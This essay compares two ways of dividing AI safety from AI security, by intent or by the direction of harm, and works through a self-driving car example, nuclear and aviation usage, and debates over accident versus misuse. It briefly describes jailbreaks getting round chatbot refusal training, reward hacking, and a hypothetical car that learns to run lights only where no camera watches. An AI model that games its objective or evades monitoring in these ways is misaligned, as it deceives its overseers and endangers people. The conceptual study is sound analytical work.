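# Safety versus security in AI: dividing them by malicious intent or by the direction of harm

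## The two words and the two ways of dividing them

AI safety and AI security are overlapping fields that deal with harm involving artificial intelligence. Older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, have long kept safety and security apart, often with separate staff and rules. People who work on AI risk inherited both words but no agreed way to divide them. Two distinctions are common. The first is whether anybody intended the harm, and the second is whether the system harmed its surroundings or the surroundings harmed the system. The two often give the same answer, which is probably why people switch between them without noticing.

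A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian shows how the two ways of dividing safety from security differ. Consider three cases. In the first, the software mistakes the sheen of a wet road for dry asphalt, and the car brakes too late. In the second, a hacker disables the brakes through the car's data connection. In the third, the car works properly, and its owner uses it to run down a neighbour.

Under the *split by intent*, harm that someone meant to cause is a security matter and all other harm is a safety matter. Under the *split by direction*, harm the system does to the world is a safety matter and harm the world does to the system is a security matter. Bieder and Pettersen Gould, in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), a collection on hazardous industries, trace most academic definitions to these two distinctions and note that some authors combine them.

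The crash on the wet road is a safety matter under both rules, because nobody meant it and the harm went from the car to the pedestrian. The owner's attack is a security matter under the split by intent, because he meant to hurt his neighbour, but a safety matter under the split by direction, because the harm again went from the car outward and nothing happened to the car itself.

The split by intent gives the hacked car one label, security, because the hacker meant to do damage throughout. The split by direction gives it two, because harm crosses the line between car and world twice, first inward when the hacker breaks the brakes (security), then outward when the car hits someone (safety). Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe this chain in general terms. An adversary compromises some protected property of an AI system,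 and the system then behaves abnormally and harms its surroundings. The initial compromise is a security failure, and the resulting harm belongs to safety.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use nearly the same example, in which an attacker hijacks an autonomous vehicle and causes a crash. They too call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure. These labels fit a little awkwardly with their definitions, which rest on intent, because in most versions of the story the attacker wants the crash. The labels could still be consistent, since the paper defines safety as the avoidance of "unintended harmful outcomes" without specifying whose intentions count, and the manufacturer didn't intend a crash. But it seems likelier that they were also using the direction of harm without saying so.

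### The basic terms

*Safety*, in its widest engineering sense, is freedom from accidents. That is how Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer at MIT, defines it in a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's collection. An accident, for her, is any undesired or unplanned event that ends in a loss, and the people with a stake in the system decide what counts as a loss. A car that never hits anything, whatever the reason, is safe in this sense. Nothing in the definition depends on causes, so a crash that a hacker brings about is an accident too, and security becomes a part of safety. Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers, in the same collection, also place security inside safety, as the part that concerns intentional harm. (So the split by intent doesn't force anyone to treat the two as separate territories. It can equally mark off a province within one.)

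Most engineers use *security* to mean protection against attack. Lin and colleagues count an AI system as secure if it is resilient to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A car that accepts only software updates with its manufacturer's cryptographic signature has some security. Qi and colleagues define security by both intent and the direction of harm, as protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. If direction alone defined security, it would also include protecting the car's electronics from a lightning strike.

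A system can be safe without being secure, and vice versa. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a vehicle that drives safely in normal conditions but can be hacked remotely, and a medical AI that protects its data well but harms patients because of embedded biases.

A *hazard*, in Leveson's definition, is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside are bad enough. On a wet road, the hazard is a car travelling too fast to stop, not the road itself. Her own example is an aircraft too close to a mountain, where the hazard is the aircraft's position because designers can do something about the aircraft and nothing about the mountain. This matters for the split by direction. On Leveson's account, the rain that wet the road is a background condition and the trouble starts with the car, though one might object that the rain acted on the car first.

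The word *threat* usually implies that someone is behind the danger. A criminal gang that plans to jam the sensors of delivery vehicles is a threat, while an icy bridge is a hazard. The usage is loose, though, and Leveson herself writes of the threat that bad weather poses to an aircraft. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker exploits, such as an unprotected data port. Leveson treats it as basically equivalent to a hazard.

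An *adversary* is a party that deliberately works to cause harm or defeat a protection, and that changes tactics when blocked. This ability to adapt is the main reason for giving intent a category of its own. A hacker who finds a car's brakes newly protected tries the steering, whereas rain doesn't change in response to better tyres. IRSN's *Approche comparative entre sûreté et sécurité nucléaires* (2009), a comparison by France's institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, makes the same point by contrasting a burst pipe with a saboteur, who can reason and find a way round a barrier or an access control.

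It isn't always clear who counts as an adversary. Qi and colleagues mention people who give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016. Some of Tay's users set out to make it misbehave, but it's hard to say how many of them meant harm.

The *system boundary* separates a system from the world around it. For the car, the boundary could enclose the vehicle alone or also include the manufacturer's server that sends it maps. Suppose a disgruntled employee corrupts the maps on that server. If the boundary encloses only the vehicle, the harm enters from outside, and the split by direction makes this a security matter. If it also includes the server, the tampering happens inside the system and nothing crosses inward. Leveson observes that security breaches can start inside a system and cause harm outside it, and some of the work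 that Bieder and Pettersen Gould cite adds a further category for harm a system does to itself. The split by intent does not depend on the boundary here, because the employee meant to do damage either way, but it does require someone whose intentions can be established.

*Misuse* is a person deliberately using a working AI system to harm others, as the owner does with his car. The owner breaks nothing, which separates misuse from attack. Lin and colleagues use the word much more broadly, to include a patient who relies in good faith on a chatbot's wrong medical advice and an attacker who tricks a chatbot past its filters. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing the two splits because it isolates the case they classify differently.

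A *defect* is a flaw in the model or its software that makes it fail at what it was built to do. The wet-road error is a defect because the car was built to assess the road surface and does it badly.

*Emergent misbehaviour* is harmful conduct by an AI system that its developers did not design and no attacker induced. For example, a self-driving car trained to arrive on time might learn to run red lights at junctions without cameras. "Defect" is an awkward word for this because the car succeeds at its training task, though the line between defects and emergent misbehaviour isn't sharp. The cause would be *misalignment*, a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its developers or users want. Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives under safety because no malicious person is involved. Qi and colleagues also place uncontrolled "rogue" AI under safety, as a harm that systems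 do to the world. Their agreement is somewhat uncomfortable, since a car that runs lights only where no camera can record it acts rather like someone evading a protection.

### Why usage is unsettled

Part of the trouble is that English is unusual in having two everyday words, "safety" and "security". Sarah Spiekermann, in a book chapter on safety, security and privacy, claims that most languages don't differentiate, and lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*, each of which covers both ideas. Having a single word is an obstacle in general conversation, but specialists can still make the distinction when they need it. EuroVoc, the European Union's multilingual thesaurus, gives terms for nuclear security in its entry *sécurité nucléaire* (2019). The German term is *nukleare Sicherung*, from a related noun that means something like "securing".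 The Spanish term adds an adjective (*seguridad física nuclear*, "physical nuclear security"), and the Swedish term refers to physical protection.

French has the opposite problem. It has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, and different industries use them in opposite senses.

| French usage | Preventing accidents | Preventing malicious acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | *sûreté* | *sécurité* |
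| Industry in general | *sécurité* | *sûreté* |

The nuclear row follows IRSN, which takes its definitions from the International Atomic Energy Agency: *sûreté* means proper operation and the prevention of accidents, and *sécurité* means stopping theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. The EuroVoc entry includes a warning not to confuse the two. The French government's official terminology reverses the two meanings for industry in general. In FranceTerme (2013), *sûreté industrielle* ("industrial security") covers measures against malicious acts from inside or outside a plant, and *sécurité industrielle* ("industrial safety") covers the prevention of accidents. This division isn't perfectly clean, because the definition of *sûreté industrielle* also includes reducing the consequences of accidents.

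Aviation follows the general industrial usage. DGAC (2025), the French civil aviation authority, classes intrusions, sabotage, bomb alerts and hijackings as *sûreté* events that can affect *sécurité*. A 2025 French text from the Council of the European Union likewise defines an *incident de sûreté* as one that compromises or could compromise the *sécurité* of passengers, crew, ground staff and the public. As with the hacked car, a security failure puts people in danger.

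The French nuclear sector does not use *sûreté* and *sécurité* consistently. IRSN notes that a French law of 2006 uses *sécurité nucléaire* far more broadly than IRSN does, to cover accident prevention, radiation protection, action against malicious acts and civil protection after an accident. IRSN itself first separates the two fields by cause, assigning malicious acts to *sécurité*, but about a page later it describes *sûreté* as protecting people and the environment from radiological risk whatever its origin, including malicious acts. Under the second description, sabotage that releases radiation belongs to both fields.

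Translation adds to the confusion between the two words. The English summary of a 2008 regulation in the European Parliament's *Civil aviation security* (2008) gives its purpose as common rules on civil aviation "safety", then in the next sentence calls it a regulation on civil aviation "security". The French version has *Sécurité* in its title and *sûreté* in its text. In the English edition of the *Glossary* from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, "safety" means protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in "nuclear safety". An English reader would take this definition for a mistake, but it describes French usage accurately and only the English word is wrong.

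English-speaking specialists also disagree about the two terms. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications sectors define them, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. In AI, Qi and colleagues find that some researchers treat attacks on models as a safety problem, while some security specialists treat safety as part of security. Lin and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 includes the prevention of "nefarious" uses under safety, which makes the case of the owner and his neighbour a matter of safety. Dividing by the direction of harm gives the same result, but so would a broad notion of safety as protection from everything AI might bring about.

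### What depends on the label

Whether a problem is labelled safety or security determines who handles it. In airports, Bieder and Pettersen Gould report, security screeners and safety staff have different training, use different technologies and work in completely different ways. In nuclear power, according to IRSN, safety and security may answer to different ministries, and the state is much more directly involved in security, gathering intelligence, setting the reference threats that a plant must withstand and sending the police. Safety staff share incidents widely so that other plants can learn from them, while security staff restrict information to keep it from attackers. A carmaker that files the hacked brakes under safety might publish details that another hacker could use. If it files the wet-road error under security, other manufacturers may never hear of a mistake their own cars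 could make.

Testing and funding are divided the same way. Safety engineers would test the car in more rain, and security engineers would hire people to break into it. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded that work through its GARD programme. A researcher with one idea for making a model more robust would have had to decide whether it was for safety or security. Legal rules are divided too. Lin and colleagues describe safety rules as typically built around testing before release, and security rules as built around cybersecurity standards and incident response. The duty to report an incident can also depend on the label.

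Leveson doubts that the label should matter much to the engineer. Her example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted Iran's nuclear programme and damaged centrifuges by making them spin too fast. An operator's mistake or a software error could have issued the same command, and in each case a mechanical limiter on the spin rate would have prevented the damage. The equivalent for the car would be an emergency brake that works independently of the main software and stops for any obstacle. It would help on the wet road if it braked early enough and against the hacker if he couldn't reach it, and it might even stop the owner if he couldn't switch it off. Her argument is strongest where a physical limit can block every route to the loss, and weaker when the loss is a stolen copy of the car's software, which no limit on speed or steering can prevent.

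## Dividing by whether someone meant harm

AI researchers took the split by intent from older branches of engineering. Burns, McDermid and Dobson described a version of it in *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992). The aviation researcher Karanikas, in the short review *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (2018), reads them as sorting events by whether anybody intended the harmful consequences. Other authors apply the test to acts, or to a mixture of acts and consequences. Dahlstrom and Dekker, whom Karanikas also reviews, connect security with intentional acts and safety with unintended consequences, so it is unclear how to classify a deliberate act whose consequences nobody wanted.

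The International Atomic Energy Agency mentions intent only in its definition of security. A paper for the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, quotes the agency's definitions in English. Nuclear safety includes preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from radiation. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to "theft, sabotage, unauthorized access, illegal transfer or other malicious acts".

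Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) gives a different wording of the IAEA's security definition, "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts", which doesn't require malice. A technician who takes a radioactive source home to show his children acts on purpose and without permission but doesn't want to hurt anyone, so he fits this wording much better than "malicious acts". The IAEA's safety and security glossary similarly treats sabotage as any deliberate act against a nuclear facility or nuclear material that could endanger people through radiation.

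The glossary also reproduces a footnote from the agency's basic safety principles that counts malicious acts, along with accidents and near misses, among the "incidents" that safety measures are meant to prevent. So the IAEA's notion of security depends on intent, while its notion of safety covers radiation risk from any cause. Practice seems to have been narrower. *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* (Paul, 2015) reports that safety engineers traditionally left malevolent behaviour out of their work until events such as the September 11 attacks and Stuxnet.

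The split by intent was in use in machine learning by 2016, when Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to Lin and colleagues, that paper concentrated on "accidents" and treated protection against malicious actors as a separate but closely related field. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Microsoft published in 2019, divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones. The intentional failures are attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data or stealing the model. The unintentional ones include reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Because nobody is attacking the system, reward hacking counts as unintentional no matter how persistently the system pursues its score.

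In 2025, Lin and colleagues used the same division to define AI safety and AI security. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or the conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience to intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, with the system keeping its confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the system) and availability (it keeps running). They add that a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary and a vulnerability.

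The safety definition is about what happens to people and institutions, while the security definition is about the condition of the system. The car owner who runs down his neighbour seems to fit neither, because the harm is hard to call unintended and he attacked no data, algorithm or operation. Lin and colleagues assign deliberate misuse to security in their discussion of examples, but the definition itself doesn't obviously require it.

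### Why an adversary changes the problem

Lin and colleagues use an example from computer networks to explain why intent should matter to an engineer. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, which sometimes flips a 0 to a 1. She can guard against the noise by also sending a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives and checks whether the result matches her number. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message has only about one chance in four billion of producing a match.

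Suppose Eve controls the line and wants to change "pay 100" to "pay 900". The checksum doesn't stop her, because she can apply the public formula to the altered message and send Bob the matching checksum. Alice can instead use a *message authentication code* (MAC), which works like a checksum except that the calculation also needs a secret key that only she and Bob hold. She replaces S = CRC(m) with S = MAC(m, k), where m is the message, k is the key and S is the number she sends with the message. CRC is a common kind of checksum. Eve can still alter m, but without k she can't work out the S that Bob will expect.

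Eve might then record one of Alice's genuine messages and resend it, since its code is still valid. Practical systems therefore also number or date their messages. Alice would have no reason to consider this attack if noise on the line were her only concern.

Lin and colleagues conclude that safety and security need different "toolboxes", with error-detecting codes for noise and cryptography for Eve. The example only partly supports this. An authentication code also detects noise, because an accidentally altered message fails Bob's check just as a forged one does. Alice could therefore drop the checksum, which is useless against an attacker. She might still want a code that lets Bob repair damaged messages, since on a bad line he would otherwise reject nearly everything. In this example, then, repair is the only task that still needs a separate tool for accidents.

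The other argument for dividing by intent is that accidents are easier to quantify than attacks. The IAEA notes in its glossary that safety specialists often calculate risk from the observed or modelled frequencies of random events, but that likelihoods in security are very unlikely to be quantifiable because they usually depend on human decisions. For example, an engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but not how often someone will decide to jam one.

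Suppose the self-driving car's vision software has a flaw that one input in a million triggers, and the manufacturer tests the software on 100,000 ordinary images. Each image has a 0.999999 chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 9.5%. In general, for n inputs and a failure rate of p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

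| Source of the inputs | Number of inputs | Chance of triggering the flaw at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 100,000 | about 9.5% |
| Attacker guessing blindly | 1,000,000 | about 63% |
| Attacker who knows the input | 1 | 100% |

The blind attacker has only a 63% chance of finding the flaw in a million tries because some of his guesses repeat earlier ones. If there were exactly a million possible inputs and he kept a list, he would be sure to find the flaw by the millionth try. He is also unusually inefficient. If he learned from each try which half of the remaining inputs contained the flaw, he would need only about twenty tries. Once he has found the flaw, the one-in-a-million rate no longer limits him, and he can pass the input on to anyone.

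The manufacturer's test is still worth running. If 100,000 independent tests produce no failures, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If they also estimate how many images the cars will process, they can calculate an upper limit on the number of accidental failures. But the same result gives almost no reassurance about attacks, because an attacker needs only one input that causes a failure.

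All of these figures assume that every input has the same one-in-a-million chance of triggering the flaw, independently of the others, which isn't true of real driving. If the trigger is a particular glare on wet asphalt, thousands of cars may meet it on one rainy evening and none for a month afterwards. The average is still 0.1 failures per 100,000 images, but the failures come in clusters, so a given batch of tests is less likely to contain one and a bad evening is much worse than average. Testing in a dry region could miss the flaw altogether. So safety engineers can estimate the rate of chance failures only as well as their test conditions match the conditions of use, and the contrast with security is less sharp than it looks in the table.

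Scale also blurs the distinction between accident and attack. A fleet that processes ten million images a day would meet the flaw about ten times a day without an attacker, who would add only the choice of time and place.

The calculation also doesn't depend on malice. What separates the bottom row of the table from the top one is that somebody has searched for the input, and a hobbyist who enjoys making cars misread signs searches as well as a murderer does. Equally, a murderer with one try and no knowledge of the software is no more dangerous to it than an ordinary driver. Intent is a good proxy for search, because people who want to do harm usually look for a way and curious people usually stop earlier. It is only a proxy, though, and the case for the split by intent is weaker wherever something other than an ill-wisher does the searching. (Whether an AI system could itself be the searcher,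 and whether that would count as intent, is a harder problem.)

Another practical reason to ask about intent is that the answer can reverse the advice. Baird, also covered in Karanikas's review, observes that a product that is easy to use is often safer but usually also easy to exploit. If a car's brake controller can be reset with one button, a mechanic is less likely to make a mistake, but a thief can also reset it more easily. Lin and colleagues mention a similar tension in AI, where training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

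### Whose intent, and intent to do what

Dividing safety from security by intent requires specifying what the person must have intended. Karanikas argues that intent can serve as a criterion only when it refers to the outcome, because many accidents happen when someone deliberately does something that turns out to be wrong. For example, an engineer might turn down a car's obstacle sensor because the car keeps braking for plastic bags, and the car might then fail to brake for a child. She meant to change the setting but not to cause the crash. If a deliberate act were enough, this would be a security matter, and so would a large share of ordinary industrial accidents.

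Some definitions don't meet this condition. According to Karanikas, Young and Leveson describe safety experts as working on unintentional actions by benevolent people and security experts as working on intentional actions by malevolent people. The engineer with the sensor is benevolent but acted intentionally, so she fits neither description. In the IAEA's phrase "intentional unauthorized acts", "intentional" also describes the act, though "unauthorized" excludes her if she had permission to change the setting.

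If the test is whether someone meant each outcome, a single chain of events can get two labels. Suppose a thief copies the car's driving software to sell it and damages a file by mistake, which makes the car crash the next day. He meant the theft but not the crash, so the theft is a security matter and the crash, strictly, is a safety matter. Lin and colleagues' two labels for the hijacked vehicle would fit this version of the story.

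Dividing harms by intent also requires deciding whose intent counts. A car crash might involve a hacker, the car's owner, the engineers who designed it and the executives who approved it for sale, and they may all have wanted different things. The most natural reading is that a harm is intentional if anybody whose actions led to it wanted it. But Lin and colleagues mostly have in mind an outsider who attacks the system, whereas people who argue about catastrophic risks from AI usually mean the developers' intentions. A malicious customer therefore counts as an adversary under the first approach but may not be considered at all under the second.

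In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. This seems to be an easy case for the split by intent, which makes the crash a security event because he intended it. Yet it was investigated as a safety event, which Karanikas finds strange.

Crash investigators start with wreckage and recordings, and they don't yet know what anybody intended. The same crash could result from a deliberate act, a pilot's heart attack or a fault in the autopilot. If the label "safety" or "security" depends on intent, investigators may only be able to assign it late, or never if there is less evidence. Plenty of useful distinctions are hard to apply, so this doesn't show that dividing by intent is wrong, but it does make the rule awkward for deciding who should respond in the first hours.

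The case is also awkward for designers, who must choose protections before anyone has formed an intention. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors against hijackers, and this door kept the captain out. Dahlstrom and Dekker had used the locked cockpit door as an example of conflict between safety and security years before the crash. Requiring two people in the cockpit at all times would help if a pilot collapsed and might help if he wanted to crash the aircraft. An engineer assessing that rule gains little from deciding which of the two she is guarding against.

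Some specialists define security without reference to intent. ABB, an engineering company that Karanikas cites, counts unwanted penetration of a system, interference with its operation and improper access to confidential information as security problems whether or not anybody meant them. If an employee of an AI company uploaded a confidential model to a public website by mistake, dividing by intent would make this a safety matter, but the company would almost certainly call its security team. Lin and colleagues face the same difficulty when they quote the International AI Safety Report, which describes security as resilience to technical interference, including leaks of a model's source code. That description also covers accidental leaks. In slides for a talk in October 2025, Lin and colleagues claim that security would be unnecessary in a world without malicious intent. Such a world would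 still need something to prevent careless uploads, though they could reasonably reply that a leak does damage only if someone with bad intentions gets the model.

The same slides replace the two boxes with a scale from pure accident to pure attack. It starts with hardware failure, followed by design flaws such as biased training data, negligence such as poor maintenance, exploitation of known bugs, and targeted attacks. Safety covers the scale as far as negligence, and security covers the rest. The scale improves on the two boxes because it separates different kinds of unintended harm. A company that never services its cars fails in a different way from one whose supplier delivered a faulty chip, although the slides still put both under safety.

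### Whether "accident" hides negligence

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objects to dividing AI risks by intent. Writers on *existential risk* ("x-risk"), the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, often divide it into accidents, which the developers didn't intend, and misuse, which somebody did intend.

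Krueger thinks that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes what is likely to happen. He expects companies to deploy dangerous systems recklessly, without accounting for the harm to everyone else, as he would expect with any unregulated technology that has large side effects. In his view, calling the result an accident absolves the people responsible, who should have known better and in some cases certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Most people are just somewhat selfish, he writes, and will accept some risk to humanity for a large personal benefit. He later added that he objects less to the words themselves than to treating them as the only two options.

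Part of the argument that followed was about whether the word "accident" implies that nobody is to blame. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes gave the example of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. The presidential commission that investigated it had "accident" in its name, and its report assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. People use the word both ways. In aviation and nuclear power it is closer to Leveson's sense of an unplanned loss, which doesn't imply anything about fault, and Krueger's worry applies mainly to readers who don't know that sense.

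Byrnes also defended the underlying distinction. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most things people can, kills everybody, the people who switched it on either wanted that or didn't. He thinks the difference deserves a name because newcomers tend to assume that talk of extinction must be about villains, even after he has explained many times that he means the unintended case. Dividing by intent helps correct this misunderstanding, but it doesn't tell anyone how to prevent the disaster.

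Rob Bensinger drew the line by whether the developers intended the bad result, and proposed a rule for mixed cases. If someone tried to become a dictator with the help of an AI, lost control of it, and caused a catastrophe he didn't want, Bensinger would count this as an accident, because what a person wanted makes no difference if he is completely unable to get it. This agrees with Karanikas's view that the outcome itself must be intended. Oddly, the rule puts a man with plainly malicious aims in the same category as a careless laboratory, but Bensinger accepts this because events would unfold in much the same way in both cases.

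He also opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", which another commenter had suggested. He argued that researchers who heard the word would check whether they felt reckless at work, find that they didn't, and conclude that the warning was for somebody else. The word would also direct attention to the developers' psychology and away from the AI's properties. These are good objections to the word, but the second also counts against dividing by intent in general, since any rule about what people meant has the same effect.

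Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" means that the developers sought the outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. A company might know that its product will injure some people, regret this, and sell it anyway. Those injuries are unintended in the first sense but intended in the second. Elsewhere in the discussion, Krueger says flatly that a known side effect is not an accident. If he is right, ordinary commercial decisions fall on both sides of the line between safety and security, and if he is wrong, "unintended" includes harms that somebody calculated in advance. Because both results are awkward, the few people who state which sense they mean when they use the split by intent are probably right to do so.

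Krueger calls most of the risk "structural" and compares it to climate change. The term comes from a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who argued that people should look beyond misuse and accidents to how a technology changes the environment in which everyone acts. They asked, for example, whether it makes attack harder to tell from defence, whether it creates trade-offs between private gain and public harm or between performance and safety, and whether it makes competition seem winner-take-all. Social scientists often contrast "structure" in this sense with "agency", the choices of particular actors.

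The wet-road crash illustrates what this adds. Suppose five carmakers are racing to sell the first self-driving car, and each cuts its wet-weather testing because it expects the others to. A car then brakes too late. The crash is still a safety matter, and an engineer will still find a defect in the software. But classifying the crash and finding the defect would not reveal the race, which will lead to a similar crash at another company after this defect is fixed.

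Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two, and the example suggests that this is the better way to use it. A crash can be an accident and also have structural causes. If structure were a third category, people would have to choose between the categories, often arbitrarily. Shah also observed that "structural" sounds, even more than "accident" does, as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric. He still thought that structure often describes reality better, and worried that people who talk only about accidents will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

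Byrnes came to agree, for his own reason, that "accident versus misuse" is a bad way to divide existential risk. Suppose two countries fight a war with AGIs on both sides, each system does what its generals want, and the war wipes out humanity. The systems didn't malfunction, and Byrnes wouldn't necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. But he still thought there was a fairly solid difference between an AI doing what its designers specifically intended and an AI doing what they never wanted. Krueger doubted even that, since the generals didn't intend extinction either. He suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications, because people have definite wishes about some results of their actions and no particular wish about the rest.

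### How often lists of AI risks specify intent

There is some evidence on how people who write about AI risk use intent in practice. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere maintain a database of risks collected from published lists and classifications, and they record whether each risk is intentional. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the shares of risks by intent for a March 2025 version of the database, which contains 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

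| Intent | Definition | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 34% |
| Unintentional | An unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| Other | The source doesn't clearly specify intent | 31% |

The database has since grown. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new risk categories in December 2025, and *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 documents, with enough information to classify 1,480 of the risks by cause. Additions of that size could have moved any of the three shares by perhaps eight percentage points at most, unless the team also reclassified older entries.

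The percentages are shares of the risk descriptions in published documents, so the near-equal split between intentional and unintentional doesn't mean that half of the harm from AI is deliberate. They aren't weighted by how likely or serious each risk is, and a risk that many authors mention can be counted many times. The coders also classified each risk as its source described it.

"Intentional" has a wider meaning here than in the split by intent. It covers any outcome that was expected in pursuing a goal, so the company that knowingly sells a product that will injure some people counts as causing intentional harm. Krueger's question to Bensinger uses this broad sense. The figures of Slattery and colleagues suggest that the difference is large. Of the subjects they sort risks into, the two closest to malice are malicious actors and misuse, with 16% of the risks, and security vulnerabilities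 and attacks, with 7%. Even if all of these were intentional, they would make up only about two thirds of the intentional risks. The rest must be in areas such as discrimination, the economy or the behaviour of AI systems themselves, where most people wouldn't expect an adversary.

The "other" row contains risks for which the source did not specify intent, and it should not be confused with structural risk. For example, a source may warn that AI could leak personal data without specifying whether a thief or a programming error would be the cause. Nearly a third of the entries are like this. Someone who sorted the whole database by intent, using the repository's broad definition, could therefore assign anywhere from 34% to 65% of the risks to security, depending on how they classified these entries.

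## Dividing by the direction of harm, and combining the two rules

Dividing by the direction of harm ignores motive, so a flood threatens a factory's security just as a burglary does. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) discusses how Chinese engineers should translate "safety" and "security", which are both *anquan* in ordinary Chinese. It takes a concise version of the rule from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the assurance of critical systems, who present it as the traditional usage in their field.

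Applying the rule takes four steps: draw the system boundary, find where the harm starts, find where it lands, and assign the label. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to look for tumours in chest scans, and the boundary encloses the model, the software that runs it and the computers. The model misses a tumour because its training scans came mostly from older patients. The harm starts inside the boundary and lands on a patient outside it, so this is a safety matter. If a power surge from the street destroys the computers, the harm starts outside and lands inside, so it is a security matter, although the hospital would probably call an electrician rather than its security team.

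The third step is hard because it isn't obvious what counts as harm to an AI system. Suppose an attacker adds a pattern to a scan, too faint for a radiologist to notice, and the model misses a tumour. The model hasn't changed, and it reads the next scan correctly. Qi and colleagues handle such cases by asking whether the system has lost a property that needs protecting. The pattern breaks the system's integrity because the model no longer works free from manipulation. An attacker who extracts patients' records from the model breaks confidentiality, and one who overloads it with dummy requests breaks availability.

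They use the same idea to defend research on *jailbreaking*, which means getting a chatbot to break its own rules by wording requests cleverly. Critics of this research argue that a jailbroken chatbot's advice on building a bomb is too naive to endanger anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that the chatbot's guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if little harm follows outside. They also expect practice on today's guardrails to help when models become more dangerous. That is a reasonable argument about what to study, but it makes the direction of harm depend partly on judgment, since somebody first has to decide which properties are critical, and a guardrail matters mainly because of the harm it prevents outside.

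### What to protect, and from whom

Qi and colleagues compare safety and security along four dimensions: the objective of protection, the threat model, the framing of the problem, and governance and liability. The *objective of protection* is what engineers are trying to protect, either the outside world or the system, and it corresponds roughly to the split by direction of harm. The *threat model* is what they assume about the source of harm, in particular whether there is an adversary, and it corresponds roughly to the split by intent. The two dimensions are separate, so an engineer can protect the outside world against adversaries as well as accidents.

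The separation helps in judging whether a protection works. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, mainly to protect people outside the system. The training reduces harm in ordinary use, but jailbreaks get round it. Qi and colleagues would judge it separately for each threat model, whereas some people conclude from the jailbreaks that it is worthless. They cite a 2019 study of image classifiers by Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that a defence that had failed as security, because attackers had bypassed it, could still help against accidents by making a classifier substantially more robust to common kinds of image corruption.

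The threat model also affects which quantity engineers minimise. Let L(θ, x) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with settings θ does on input x. To reduce accidents, engineers usually choose θ to minimise the average loss, E[L(θ, x)], over the inputs they expect. To defend against an adversary, they try to minimise the maximum loss, max L(θ, x), over the inputs the adversary could supply. Suppose model A fails completely (a loss of 1) on one input in a million and is perfect otherwise, while model B has a loss of 0.01 on every input. Model A is better for reducing the average loss, but model B is better against an adversary who can find the input on which A fails.

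| | Average loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Model A is ten thousand times better on average, and model B is a hundred times better in the worst case. Which one to prefer depends on whether anybody is looking for the bad input, not on the direction of harm. The hospital can estimate how often power surges happen, even though a surge harms the system. Engineers have to consider the worst case when a fraudster rewords his request until a chatbot helps him, even though his victims are outside the system. So dividing by direction identifies what engineers are protecting but gives them little help in choosing a method.

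Qi and colleagues don't fully separate the two dimensions, though, because their definition of security requires a malicious outsider. The power surge is then neither a safety nor a security problem, since it does no harm outside the system and nobody caused it.

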